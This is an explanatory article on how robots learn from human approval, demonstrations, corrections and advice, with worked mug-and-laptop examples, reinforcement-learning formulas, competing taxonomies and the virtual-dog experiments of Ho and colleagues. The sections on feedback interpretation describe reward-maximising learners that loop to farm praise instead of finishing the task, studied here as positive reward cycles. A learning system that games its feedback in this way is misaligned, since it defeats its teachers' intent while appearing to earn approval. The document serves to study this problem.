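# Approval and disapproval compared with demonstration, correction and advice in teaching robots

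## Background: how a robot learns a task and where a teacher comes in

Robot learning from human teachers is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a person, the teacher, gives a machine a new task or changes how it does an old one, without writing code. The learner is a robot or a simulated agent standing in for one. The teacher can judge what the learner did, perform the task while the learner records, correct the learner as it moves, or tell it what to do.

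The argument for letting ordinary users teach robots is that homes and workplaces differ so much. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, imagine a household where the red-handled knife must stay out of the dishwasher because it would rust. Manufacturers cannot program such a rule in advance, and many owners don't know how to program.

### A mug, a rack and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm on a desk has to carry a dripping mug to a drying rack. An open laptop lies on the direct path to the rack, and the owner does not want the mug to pass over it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar task, in which an arm brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet to a table and a person sitting nearby can push the arm off course.

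Suppose the arm has just swung the mug across the keyboard. The owner presses a minus button and, on a later run when the mug goes round, a plus button. Researchers call this kind of approval and disapproval "evaluative feedback", meaning a judgement of behaviour the learner has already shown. In a demonstration, the owner does the task instead, leading the arm round the laptop by hand or driving it with a controller, and the arm records the motion. A correction changes behaviour the learner has just shown and indicates what would have been better, as when the owner pushes the forearm sideways, clear of the screen. If the owner takes over the controls for a few seconds and then hands them back, the correction is an intervention. An instruction, such as "Go to the left of the laptop", is a kind of advice, which is information about what to do that the owner gives without performing the task.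 In a preference comparison, the owner watches recordings of two runs and picks the better one.

The arm has more to work out from some of these signals than from others. After the minus press, the fault could lie in the route, the speed or the tilt of the mug, and the arm has no hint of a better route. The shove gives it a direction, and a demonstration gives it a whole path. But nothing in the recording marks the laptop as the reason for the detour, so an arm that copies the path may repeat the detour after somebody has moved the laptop. The spoken instruction would still apply then, if the arm can connect the words to the objects on the desk.

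### States, rewards and returns

To design a learning algorithm, researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. In the version given in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021), at each step the learner is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r, which is a single number, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). In Losey and colleagues' model, the state is the arm's joint positions and velocities, and the action is the torques at the joints. For the mug task, the state must also include the laptop's position. Learning changes the policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

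One step's reward seldom settles whether an action was wise. Algorithms therefore work with the return, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is myopic. For a given policy, three further quantities follow:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

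V(s) = Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. The first sum runs over possible next states and the second over possible actions. Q, the action value, is the expected return from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. V, the state value, is the expected return from following the policy from the start. A is the advantage, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as the benefit of picking one action and then going back to the policy, relative to following the policy throughout.

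For example, suppose the arm is in front of the laptop and can either cross it or go round it, with γ set to 0.9. Crossing the laptop takes one step and gives a reward of −5, and the next step puts the mug in the rack and gives a reward of 10. Going round gives no reward for two steps, then the same reward of 10 on the third.

| First action | Rewards in order | Q | A if the arm picks each option half the time (V = 6.05) | A if the arm always goes round (V = 8.1) |
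|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the laptop | −5, 10 | 4 | −2.05 | −4.1 |
| Go round it | 0, 0, 10 | 8.1 | +2.05 | 0 |

Going round has the same Q under both policies, but its advantage falls from 2.05 to zero once the arm always goes round, because advantage compares an action with the learner's own usual behaviour. Without the penalty of 5, crossing scores 9, more than the 8.1 for going round, and the arm takes the short way over the keyboard because no part of the reward depends on the laptop. If the penalty stays but γ is 0, going round and standing still both score 0, so the arm has no reason to set off for the rack.

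Someone has to supply that penalty. Losey and colleagues write the task reward as a weighted sum of features, such as how upright the cup is or how close it stays to the table, and assume that the person knows the right weights and the robot does not. The robot can then treat the teacher's signals as evidence about the weights. Other methods use the signals to change the policy directly, without estimating a reward.

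### Two ways to turn a signal into a policy

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return by trying actions and keeping account of what they earn. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this kind, the learner stores an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step it moves the latest estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

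Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The arm starts with every estimate at zero and a learning rate α of 0.5. The first crossing brings −5 and moves the estimate for crossing to −2.5. Placing the mug then brings 10 and moves the estimate for that last step to 5. On the second crossing the target is −5 + 0.9 × 5, or −0.5, and the estimate for crossing rises to −1.5. With more runs it approaches 4, because the estimate for crossing also takes into account the later reward for placing the mug at the rack.

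Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. They make an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an action with near-zero advantage should cause only a small update.

Credit assignment means tracing an outcome to its cause, which is hard on a real robot. *π∗0.6* (2025), a post from Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, gives the example of an arm that struggles to fit the portafilter into an espresso machine. The mistake may have happened much earlier, when the arm grasped the portafilter at the wrong angle.

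Supervised learning uses examples instead of a reward. Each example pairs an input with the right answer, called the label, and the learner adjusts itself until its own answers come close to the labels. For a robot, the input is what the cameras and joint sensors recorded at some moment of a demonstration, and the label is what the teacher made the arm do next. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) states the goal as minimising the discrepancy between predicted and expert actions. This method is called behavioural cloning. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses demonstrations to infer the reward that would explain them.

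A reward scores the action the learner took without showing whether a better one existed, while a label gives the right action regardless of what the learner did. A learner that receives only rewards must therefore explore, and exploration can fail completely. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data* describes a 2017 attempt to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. With a reward only for completing the task, the researchers could not get it to work. When they added rewards for intermediate steps, the robot succeeded after 50 hours of training, but its technique was awkward. When they added 25 human demonstrations, the robot needed about six hours and hammered better.

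The plus and minus buttons do not clearly belong to either scheme. Suppose the owner praises the arm for going round the laptop and stops pressing once it does so every time. If the algorithm treats presses as reward, going round loses its value and the arm may drop the habit, but if it treats them as advantage, silence is the correct signal (the zero in the last column of the table) and the arm can keep the habit.

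### From the advice taker to the reward button

The wish to teach a machine as one teaches a child goes back to Alan Turing in 1950, according to Najar and Chetouani. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1958) made a concrete proposal, the "advice taker", a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and deduce consequences from them. People would improve its behaviour by making statements to it, and would need to know little about how it worked. McCarthy's premise was that a program can learn only what somebody could also tell it. The first working advice-taking system, by Hayes-Roth and colleagues, took in concepts, rules and heuristics for a card game, which people had to write as expressions in the programming language LISP.

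Robotics researchers developed learning from demonstration under many names, including programming by demonstration, learning by showing and assembly plan from observation. When Chernova and Thomaz looked back on this work in 2014, it spanned more than 30 years. Some of it was intended for trained experts to use as teachers, on control problems that are hard to program because nobody has a good model of the machine's dynamics.

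In reinforcement learning, the reward normally came from a function that the designer wrote before training began. Between roughly 2000 and 2010, several groups instead had a person watch the learner and press a button or key to reward or punish it. Najar and Chetouani list Isbell, Kaplan, Thomaz, and Knox and Stone among the researchers who worked with this evaluative feedback. The change to the code can be small, since a number from the person replaces the function's output. But people run out of patience and give inconsistent input, and Chernova and Thomaz point out that traditional machine learning methods were not designed for such teachers.

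### How robots are taught in 2026

Robots now start learning manual tasks from large numbers of demonstrations. The learner is typically a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a command in words and outputs movements. Demonstrations are usually recorded by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task with a set of controls. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that teleoperation is still widely used because recordings from the robot itself match what it can physically do. It is also expensive, since it ties up a robot and an operator, and clumsy, since operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches. An operator can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). China reportedly had 40 state-owned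 centres for collecting robot data by the end of 2025 (Chen, *Take Ten-Thousand*).

To cut costs, companies have moved towards recording people without a robot. People do chores with cameras on their heads, or wear gloves and exoskeletons that make them move more like a machine. ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that Xiaomi first trained a model on 100,000 hours of such robot-free recordings, then refined it on a mixture that included over 7,200 hours from real robots. The largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks holds 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. Walking is the exception, since nearly every company that makes humanoids teaches it by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a virtual robot can make millions of attempts.

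Robots trained only on demonstrations tend to work some of the time. Physical Intelligence says that getting a robot to succeed in about half its attempts is the easy part, and it attributes the remaining failures to compounding errors. A small mistake puts the arm in a situation that the demonstrations did not cover, where a bigger mistake is more likely. Laboratories therefore add practice and correction.

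In *π∗0.6* (2025), the paper behind the company's post, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues describe one such programme in detail. They trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let the robot attempt each task while an expert watched some of the runs and took over when the robot went wrong. Each run received a label of success or failure, which the system converts into reward: −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large negative number at a failed one. A second network learns from these rewards to predict V, in effect the number of steps left, and the system uses its predictions to estimate the advantage of each action. The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with a tag that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. Actions from expert takeovers always get the positive tag, on the assumption that experts correct well. In use, the robot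 runs with the tag set to positive.

On the hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, the method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. Amin and colleagues do not think takeovers alone could have achieved these results, because a takeover disrupts the run, its quality varies even among experts, and it does little to improve subtle aspects of performance such as overall speed.

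*DexHiL* (2026) also combines these methods, reusing takeovers as training data for a robot with a dexterous hand and giving the corrective segments extra emphasis. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) adds human scores from 1 to 5 for the quality of a run and human labels for mistakes, so the model can train on poor runs without treating them as the standard. People can also coach the robot in words, one step at a time, through an unfamiliar job such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The coaching then serves as training data for a higher-level policy that issues the steps itself. In these systems, people give evaluative feedback mainly by judging recorded runs. A success label on the mug run would arrive long after the mug crossed the keyboard, and the value network would have to identify that moment.

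Researchers disagree about how far human correction can advance robot learning. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, considers it untenable for people to correct a model on every new task until it is reliable, and expects reinforcement learning in simulations of real settings to take over. Vedder also points to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model trained partly on first-person human video and teleoperation data, which can control robots on basic tasks without further training. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* argues that the focus on huge collections of recordings, from which robots learn in isolation, has overshadowed teaching in which person and robot interact during learning. Such teaching could need fewer examples and fit the robot more closely to what its user wants. It is also the only option for an owner with one robot arm and a laptop, who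 is not going to record thousands of hours of data.

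## How to tell which kind of teaching signal a person is sending

A teacher can use a joystick to give a demonstration, a correction or a score out of ten, so the device does not show which kind of signal the teacher is sending. The use of speech does not show it either. The kinds differ in content and timing, and six questions are enough to classify most cases.

### Six questions

One way to tell teaching signals apart is by whether the teacher performs the task. A demonstration requires this, while approval, advice and comparisons do not. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add a middle category, called co-generative, in which the person and the learner share control. The owner's push on the robot's forearm is co-generative, because the motors are still carrying the mug while the owner shifts its path.

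One way to tell an instruction from a correction is to check whether it concerns future or past behaviour. "Left of the laptop" is an instruction if the owner says it before the arm sets off, and a correction if the mug has already crossed the keyboard. In the second case, Najar and Chetouani point out, the learner has to attach the words to the earlier state instead of the current one. An arm that attaches them to the current state will learn to swerve left beside the rack, where nothing is in the way.

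A teaching signal can either evaluate what the robot did or indicate what would be right. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) separates feedback on "how well" the learner performs from feedback on "how to improve". If the person could have sent the signal without knowing a better route, it is probably an evaluation. For example, anyone can press minus when the robot's mug drips on the keys.

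Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, distinguish four kinds of teaching signal, since judgements and corrections can each be absolute or relative. A score is an absolute judgement and a comparison is a relative one. An absolute correction gives the action the robot should have taken, while a relative correction gives only a direction of change, such as "slower". Celemin and colleagues expect relative signals to take less mental effort from the teacher, but the learner may need more of them.

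A signal can also be about one action, a whole attempt, a feature of the behaviour (such as the distance between liquids and electronics) or a goal. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, judging a whole attempt gives the person more context but leaves the learner to work out which part led to the judgement, while judging every action is easy to learn from but tedious. Some methods fall in between. In reward sketching, for example, the teacher watches a recording and draws a curve with the mouse, high where the run goes well and low where it goes badly.

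The last question is whether the person meant to teach. A leaked signal is one the person gives unintentionally, such as a frown when the arm carries a mug over the keyboard. The owner's habit of carrying mugs round the laptop is also a leaked signal if the arm's camera sees it, but it becomes a demonstration when the owner does it for the robot's benefit. Leaked signals are plentiful and take no effort from the person, but the learner has to infer what they refer to.

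Applied to the mug task, the questions give these answers:

| What the owner does | Performs the task? | Past or future | Judges or guides | Absolute or relative | About | Deliberate? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses minus as the mug crosses the keyboard | No | Past | Judges | Absolute | Action | Yes | Evaluative feedback |
| Marks a finished run as failed | No | Past | Judges | Absolute | Attempt | Yes | Evaluative feedback |
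| Picks the better of two recorded runs | No | Past | Judges | Relative | Attempt | Yes | Preference comparison |
| Leads the arm round the laptop before it has tried | Yes | Future | Guides | Absolute | Attempt | Yes | Demonstration |
| Pushes the forearm clear of the screen | Partly | Past | Guides | Relative | Action | Yes | Correction |
| Takes the controls for a few seconds | For a while | Past | Guides | Absolute | Several actions | Yes | Intervention |
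| Says "Go to the left of the laptop" before the arm moves | No | Future | Guides | Absolute | Action | Yes | Instruction |
| Says "The mug goes in the rack" | No | Future | Guides | Absolute | Goal | Yes | Instruction |
| Says "Keep liquids away from electronics" | No | Future | Guides | Absolute | Feature | Yes | Advice |
| Gasps as the mug crosses the keyboard | No | Past | Judges | Absolute | Action | No | Leaked disapproval |

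The gasp is the least certain row. The owner may have just read a bad email.

### Where the taxonomies clash

Researchers often divide the field into learning from advice, from evaluative feedback and from demonstration. Najar and Chetouani start from this division and show how much the categories overlap in practice. Several authors treat evaluative feedback as a type of advice, and a few have called demonstrations advice too. Celemin and colleagues add that others regard evaluative feedback as a form of demonstration. Different researchers have therefore classified a press of the plus button as advice, evaluative feedback or demonstration.

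Najar and Chetouani define advice as any teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without executing the task, so approval counts as advice. They separate general advice, which the teacher can give before learning starts, from contextual advice, which depends on the current state. Contextual advice is either guidance about future actions or feedback about past ones, and feedback can be evaluative or corrective. The scheme is inconsistent in one place, because corrective feedback includes corrective demonstrations, in which the teacher performs part of the task.

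For someone choosing an algorithm, it is more useful not to count approval as "advice", because the arm can act on "Go to the left" straight away, whereas a plus press means nothing until the arm has done something. The word "guidance" is also ambiguous. Najar and Chetouani found it used for interactive teaching in general, for any input that steers exploration, and for suggesting a short list of actions. "Feedback" on its own sometimes means approval and sometimes correction.

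*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* divides teaching signals into demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking, whereas Najar and Chetouani class preferences as evaluative feedback. Separating ranking from evaluation is useful in practice because an algorithm that takes one score per action cannot use a comparison of two runs without some conversion.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and describes each signal along nine dimensions instead of using a short list of types. Most of the dimensions correspond to the six questions above. Others include whether the person volunteers the signal or answers a query, how many options the person has to choose from, and whether the signal is the learner's only source of reward. The intent dimension has four values: evaluate, instruct, describe and no teaching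 intention. Demonstrations, corrections and action advice all fall under "instruct".

Other authors use two of these dimensions differently. Metz and colleagues class corrections as relative because a correction refers to something the learner did. Celemin and colleagues call a correction absolute if it supplies a complete replacement action. For the takeover on the desk, the first usage emphasizes the mistake that prompted the takeover, and the second emphasizes the motion the arm should copy.

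The other conflict is over the meaning of "explicit" and "implicit". Kaufmann and colleagues call a signal implicit if it is a side effect of actions with another purpose, so a spoken instruction is explicit. Metz and colleagues also define the dimension by whether the person gives the feedback deliberately, yet they list natural language and gestures as implicit because software needs a model to interpret them. Whether a signal is deliberate and whether it needs interpreting are separate properties. The minus button is deliberate and easy to read, a spoken instruction is deliberate but needs interpreting, and a frown is unintended and needs interpreting. An emergency stop is also easy for software to read, but the owner who hits it is trying to save the laptop, not to teach the arm, so Kaufmann and colleagues class it as implicit.

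Even an algorithm's name can mislead people about which signal it learns from. Two methods are called COACH, and someone who downloads the wrong one will give it the wrong kind of signal. COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans learns from corrections, and Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans learns from approval and disapproval. Celemin and colleagues added a letter to each acronym to distinguish them.

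### Why "human feedback" now covers nearly everything

The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" first meant learning from relative judgements, mainly comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how its meaning widened. In their account, the older preference-based reinforcement learning covers comparisons and rankings, while reinforcement learning from human feedback also covers critique, numerical scores, corrections, action advice, implicit signals and natural language.

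The reason is that these methods first estimate a reward function and then train the policy on it. A button press, a shove and a sentence can all serve as evidence about the same reward. Metz and colleagues write this as a translation step, which turns whatever the sensors recorded into a stretch of behaviour and a value for it. A demonstration then becomes a trajectory with a high value attached, and so it counts as feedback as well. (A formal model by Jeon and colleagues goes further and treats every signal as a choice from a set of options.)

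Researchers still disagree about what counts as human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues exclude pure learning from demonstration because people usually record demonstrations before learning begins and do not respond to the learner. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) also set conventional demonstrations apart, but they describe preferences, high-level goals and records of where a person looks as kinds of feedback. Many people use "human feedback" to mean only comparisons, because comparisons dominate the training of language models. Readers therefore need to know what the researchers asked people to do before they can tell what "learned from human feedback" means for a particular robot.

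### How much a signal tells the learner

Suppose the arm can choose among eight routes to the rack, exactly one of them is right, and the arm has no idea which. Information theory measures a signal by how much uncertainty it removes. The unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such questions single out one route in eight, so a demonstration or instruction that identifies the right route gives

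log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Now suppose the arm tries a route at random and the owner says only whether it was right. One time in eight the answer is yes, which settles the matter and gives all 3 bits. Seven times in eight the answer is no, which strikes out a single route and gives log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. On average, the verdict gives

(1/8) × 3 + (7/8) × 0.19 ≈ 0.54 bits.

The gap closes as the candidates run out:

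| Routes still possible | Shown the right one | Verdict on one random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An arm that starts with eight possible routes and never repeats one needs about 4.4 verdicts of "right" or "wrong" on average to find the right route, while one demonstration would be enough. When two routes are left, "wrong" is as informative as "right" because it leaves only one possibility.

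Longer tasks widen the gap further. If the run to the rack involves ten independent choices of this kind, a full demonstration can give 30 bits, while a mark of success or failure at the end gives at most one. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the teacher never errs and that the learner knows what the signal refers to. If one verdict in ten is wrong, a verdict between two routes gives 0.53 bits instead of 1. Celemin and colleagues note that a mistaken punishment can take many further signals to undo, because it does not name the action that should have been taken instead.

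How much approval or disapproval can teach depends on what the learner tries. If the arm only ever crosses the keyboard, a second minus press adds nothing to the first (assuming a reliable owner), and even a hundred presses won't show the arm the way round. If the arm is already certain of the right route, praise for taking it adds no information about the route. Feedback of this kind teaches the most when the arm is undecided between a few plausible options. This fits a practice that Kaufmann and colleagues describe as common, which is to start a reward model from demonstrations, even poor ones, and refine it with judgements.

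Teaching by approval is less demanding, because the teacher has to recognise good behaviour but need not be able to produce it. The best evidence comes from a video-game experiment by Warnell and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe. People trained a learner called Deep TAMER by judging its play, then played the game themselves, and the learner did better. The experiment covered only one game, but it shows that a trainer's own skill need not limit the learner's.

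Zhang and colleagues say that people struggle to judge whether a particular action in a particular state is good when a simulated body has many joints, and that people find it more natural to compare the results of two stretches of movement.

### Comparisons, takeovers and "no, left"

A comparison resembles approval because it judges past behaviour, but the preferred behaviour may still be bad. If both recorded runs cross the keyboard, the owner might pick the slower one, and the arm cannot tell from that choice that both were unacceptable. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* gives the example of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to walk. If two gaits are both uncomfortable, the wearer will find it hard to rank them.

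With the eight routes, how much the arm learns from a comparison depends on which pair it shows. If it shows two routes at random, and the owner picks the correct one when it is there and otherwise tosses a coin, the answer gives 0.25 bits on average, less than half of what a plain verdict on one route would give. If the routes lie side by side from left to right, and the owner prefers whichever is closer to the correct one, comparing the two in the middle cuts eight candidates to four, which is a full bit. When each answer carries little information, the learner can also mistake an accidental feature of the recordings for something the owner prefers. In the example above, an arm might infer that its owner likes slow runs. Some interfaces offer a "can't compare" button, and the learner discards the pairs marked this way.

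A correction can also serve as a comparison. In work by Jain and colleagues, which Celemin and colleagues describe, the teacher slightly adjusts the trajectory the robot proposes. The algorithm records this correction as a comparison in which the adjusted trajectory ranks above the original, so the teacher doesn't have to produce the best trajectory in one step.

Takeovers are harder to place, because they combine several signals. When the owner grabs the controls as the mug nears the laptop, the moment of grabbing is a judgement that something was going wrong. The motion that follows is a short demonstration of how to recover. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) treats interventions as absolute corrections, which makes use of the motion. Zhang and colleagues discuss a method in which the supervisor only blocks catastrophic actions, and they read each block as strong negative feedback. Both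 readings are sound for the cases they describe. A block tells the arm what to avoid and leaves it to find an alternative, whereas a takeover also supplies one. An engineer who logs only the fact that the owner intervened has turned the second into the first. (Whether the owner's silence the rest of the time counts as approval is a further problem for methods that learn from takeovers.)

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes a physical correction as a person moving the robot by hand while supervising its attempt at a task. Algorithms then assume that the corrected motion is closer to what the person wants than the original was. Behavioural cloning makes a stronger assumption, that the teacher's motion is the right answer. If an owner hurriedly shoves the robot's forearm to move a mug away from a screen, the weaker assumption is safer,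 because the owner may not have cared exactly where the mug went.

"No, left" contains two signals. "No" is disapproval, and "left" is a relative correction that gives a direction but no distance. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* notes that natural language can cover more than one category of signal at once, and a system that expects only one will lose part of the message. Metz and colleagues mention one simple way to process spoken feedback, a sentiment classifier that reduces each remark to −1, 0 or +1. It would turn "no, left" into −1 and discard the direction. Suppose the arm had taken the fifth of the eight routes, counting from the left. A teacher who says only whether the route was correct gives 0.54 bits of information on average. A teacher who answers "left", "right" or "that's it" gives 1.41 bits on average, because "left" leaves four candidates, "right" leaves three and "that's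 it" leaves one.

A correction such as "left" also doesn't specify a distance. Many methods invent a target, for instance the arm's own action shifted by a fixed amount, and train the policy to hit it. If the shift is 5 centimetres and the laptop is 30 centimetres wide, the mug may still pass over the keys, and the training will treat that path as one the owner wanted. *From Action Labels to Sets* proposes treating a relative correction as defining a set of acceptable actions, which later corrections narrow down. In the paper's tests, in simulation and on real robots, this made learning more robust to noisy feedback. The method still depends on the system understanding the word correctly. If the owner faces the arm across the desk, the owner's left is the arm's right. "Left" might also mean the left-hand rack, which would make it an instruction about the goal.

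## What people mean when they approve or disapprove

People can mean different things when they press the plus button. Suppose the owner presses it as the arm swings the mug wide of the laptop. The press could be a reward, which the arm should try to collect as often as it can, or a message that swinging wide was right. An arm built on either reading will swing wide again on the next run, but the two can behave differently in longer tasks, where an arm that tries to collect plus presses may get more of them by never reaching the rack.

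Psychologists have often assumed the first reading. In theories of conditioning, an animal repeats whatever brought a good outcome, and a teacher's job is to supply the outcomes. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that this fails to explain some ordinary cases. In one, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences, and Allen keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading the work. A learner that cared only about praise would give up. They conclude that feedback works best as information about the value of an action. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether teachers intend their feedback that way.

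### Two learners

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) defines two learners, one for each interpretation of feedback. For both, f is a number from −1 to +1 that represents the teacher's feedback on one step.

The reward-maximising learner treats feedback as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

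The maximum is over all policies the learner could follow afterwards, and E is the expected value. In every state, the learner takes the action with the highest Q.

The action-signalling learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy π* in mind and tries to work out which one it is. It applies Bayes' rule to the history h of states, actions and feedback:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

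P(π*) is how plausible the policy was before any feedback. Each further factor is the probability that a teacher with that target would have given that feedback. The learner then takes whichever action is most probably the right one. For their interactive experiments, Ho and colleagues used these probabilities, with β set to 2:

P(f | right action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βf))

P(f | wrong action) = 1 / (1 + e^(βf))

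A score of +1 is therefore about 7.4 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. A score of 0 is equally likely after either, so silence doesn't change this learner's beliefs.

The two learners behave the same way in some tasks. If the whole task is to press one lever once, both press it. Their behaviour can also match when the reward-maximising learner is myopic.

### A loop that pays better than finishing

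Consider a track with three cells, A, B and Goal. The teacher wants the learner to go from A to B to Goal, and gives +1 for moving from A to B, −0.5 for stepping back from B to A, and +1 for moving from B to Goal, which ends the run. Each score is a sensible comment on the move. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward-maximising learner standing at B has these options:

- Finish now: 1
- Go back once, return and finish: −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 1 = 1.21
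- Go back and forth forever: (−0.5 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.4 / 0.19 ≈ 2.1

The learner never finishes, because the praise for returning to B outweighs the scolding for leaving it. At B, a myopic learner compares +1 for moving to Goal with −0.5 for the other move, and goes straight to Goal. The action-signalling learner does the same. If it has tried both moves from B once and began with no preference, the odds that Goal is the right move are e³, or about 20 to 1. The praise for moving from A to B doesn't affect those odds, because it concerns what to do at A.

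A loop like this is a positive reward cycle. The teacher can remove it with a punishment of at least 0.71 for stepping back, since (0.9 − 0.71) / 0.19 = 1, which is no better than finishing. Other changes work too:

| What changes, with the rest as above | Value at which the learner finishes |
|---|---|
| Punishment for B to A | 0.71 or more |
| Reward for A to B | 0.76 or less |
| Reward for B to Goal | 2.11 or more |
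| Discount factor | 0.82 or less |
| Added cost for every step taken | 0.13 or more |

A learner can make a net gain on each lap and still not be trapped in the loop. With a discount factor of 0.8, a lap from B still brings −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, but looping forever is worth only 0.83, so the learner finishes. Ho and colleagues therefore define the loop formally as one that departs from the target policy and earns a higher return than following it would. They prove that if such a loop exists, a teacher whose feedback never changes cannot teach the target policy to a reward-maximising learner, because the learner ends up with the policy that earns the most and the loop earns more than the target.

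Researchers can use this to find out what people mean. Someone who uses approval as a reward to be maximised should avoid creating these loops, or at least remove them when a learner starts to exploit them, while someone who uses it as a message has no reason to notice them.

### Teaching a virtual dog

Ho and colleagues had people train a cartoon dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are garden. The dog should reach the house by the path, which takes four steps.

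In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited online each watched 24 dogs make one move apiece, covering every possible move on the grid. They responded to each move with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Afterwards they judged which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would accept being scolded twice to be praised twice. These answers let the researchers look for loops that were worthwhile by each participant's own judgments, without assuming that a treat is worth exactly twice as much as praise.

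Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that created at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of steps whose rewards add up to more than zero. One six-step loop takes the dog up the path, along the top, down through the garden and back to the start. The feedback for this loop totalled +1.20 on average (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61). A teacher who gave +1 for every right move and −1 for every wrong one would give it a total of +2, if leaving the garden counts as right. In a separate calculation with a discount factor of 0.99, the feedback of 38 participants would have led a reward-maximising dog to keep repeating a loop.

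The participants taught in different ways. One group of 15 rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, as the message reading predicts. Another 16 rewarded any move onto a path tile, even one away from the house, and punished moves onto garden tiles. Ho and colleagues call this "state training", and neither of their models predicted it. Most of these 16 had understood the task, since 11 of them mentioned the house when asked beforehand what the dog should learn. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later. The remaining eight participants fell into smaller groups. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same data, used a different measure of similarity and found groups of 17, 17 and 5, with only one person whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising dog. The experiment is therefore strong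 evidence that people do not design their feedback for such a learner, but weaker evidence that they all comment on whether each action is correct.

One possible objection is that the slider mixed physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, with praise and scolding, which are already forms of communication. Experiment 1b separated them. Forty people could give only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 could give only scolding and praise of different strengths. Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second. *Punishment*, a report of four experiments, similarly found that people expected a punishment that causes its target no loss, but carries a clear message, to work as well as one that does cause a loss.

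### Do teachers change course?

Experiment 2 gave each person a single dog to train over several "game days", because judging isolated moves by unfamiliar dogs is an odd way to teach. The researchers programmed the dog to improve no matter what the person did. In Experiment 2a, it performed perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the six-step loop on day eight. The 37 participants gave the loop +0.67 on average, less than in Experiment 1a but still a net reward.

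Experiment 2b extended the run of perfect days from two to seven. By then the average for the loop was +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. This weakens the case somewhat, because people do withdraw rewards as a learner improves, and one well-known loop can disappear as a result. But they withdrew them slowly. Correct steps along the path still earned about +0.43 after seven perfect days, and Ho and colleagues point out that other loops may have survived. A teacher who wanted to break the loops could have done so much sooner by cutting those rewards or making the punishments outweigh them.

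Experiment 3 was the most direct test, because the learners actually learned from the feedback. It had three versions with 180 participants each. Each participant trained one of six algorithms, four reward-maximising and two action-signalling, for ten game days. The dogs in Experiment 3a made a random move one time in five, while those in 3b always followed what they had learned. In 3c the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet.

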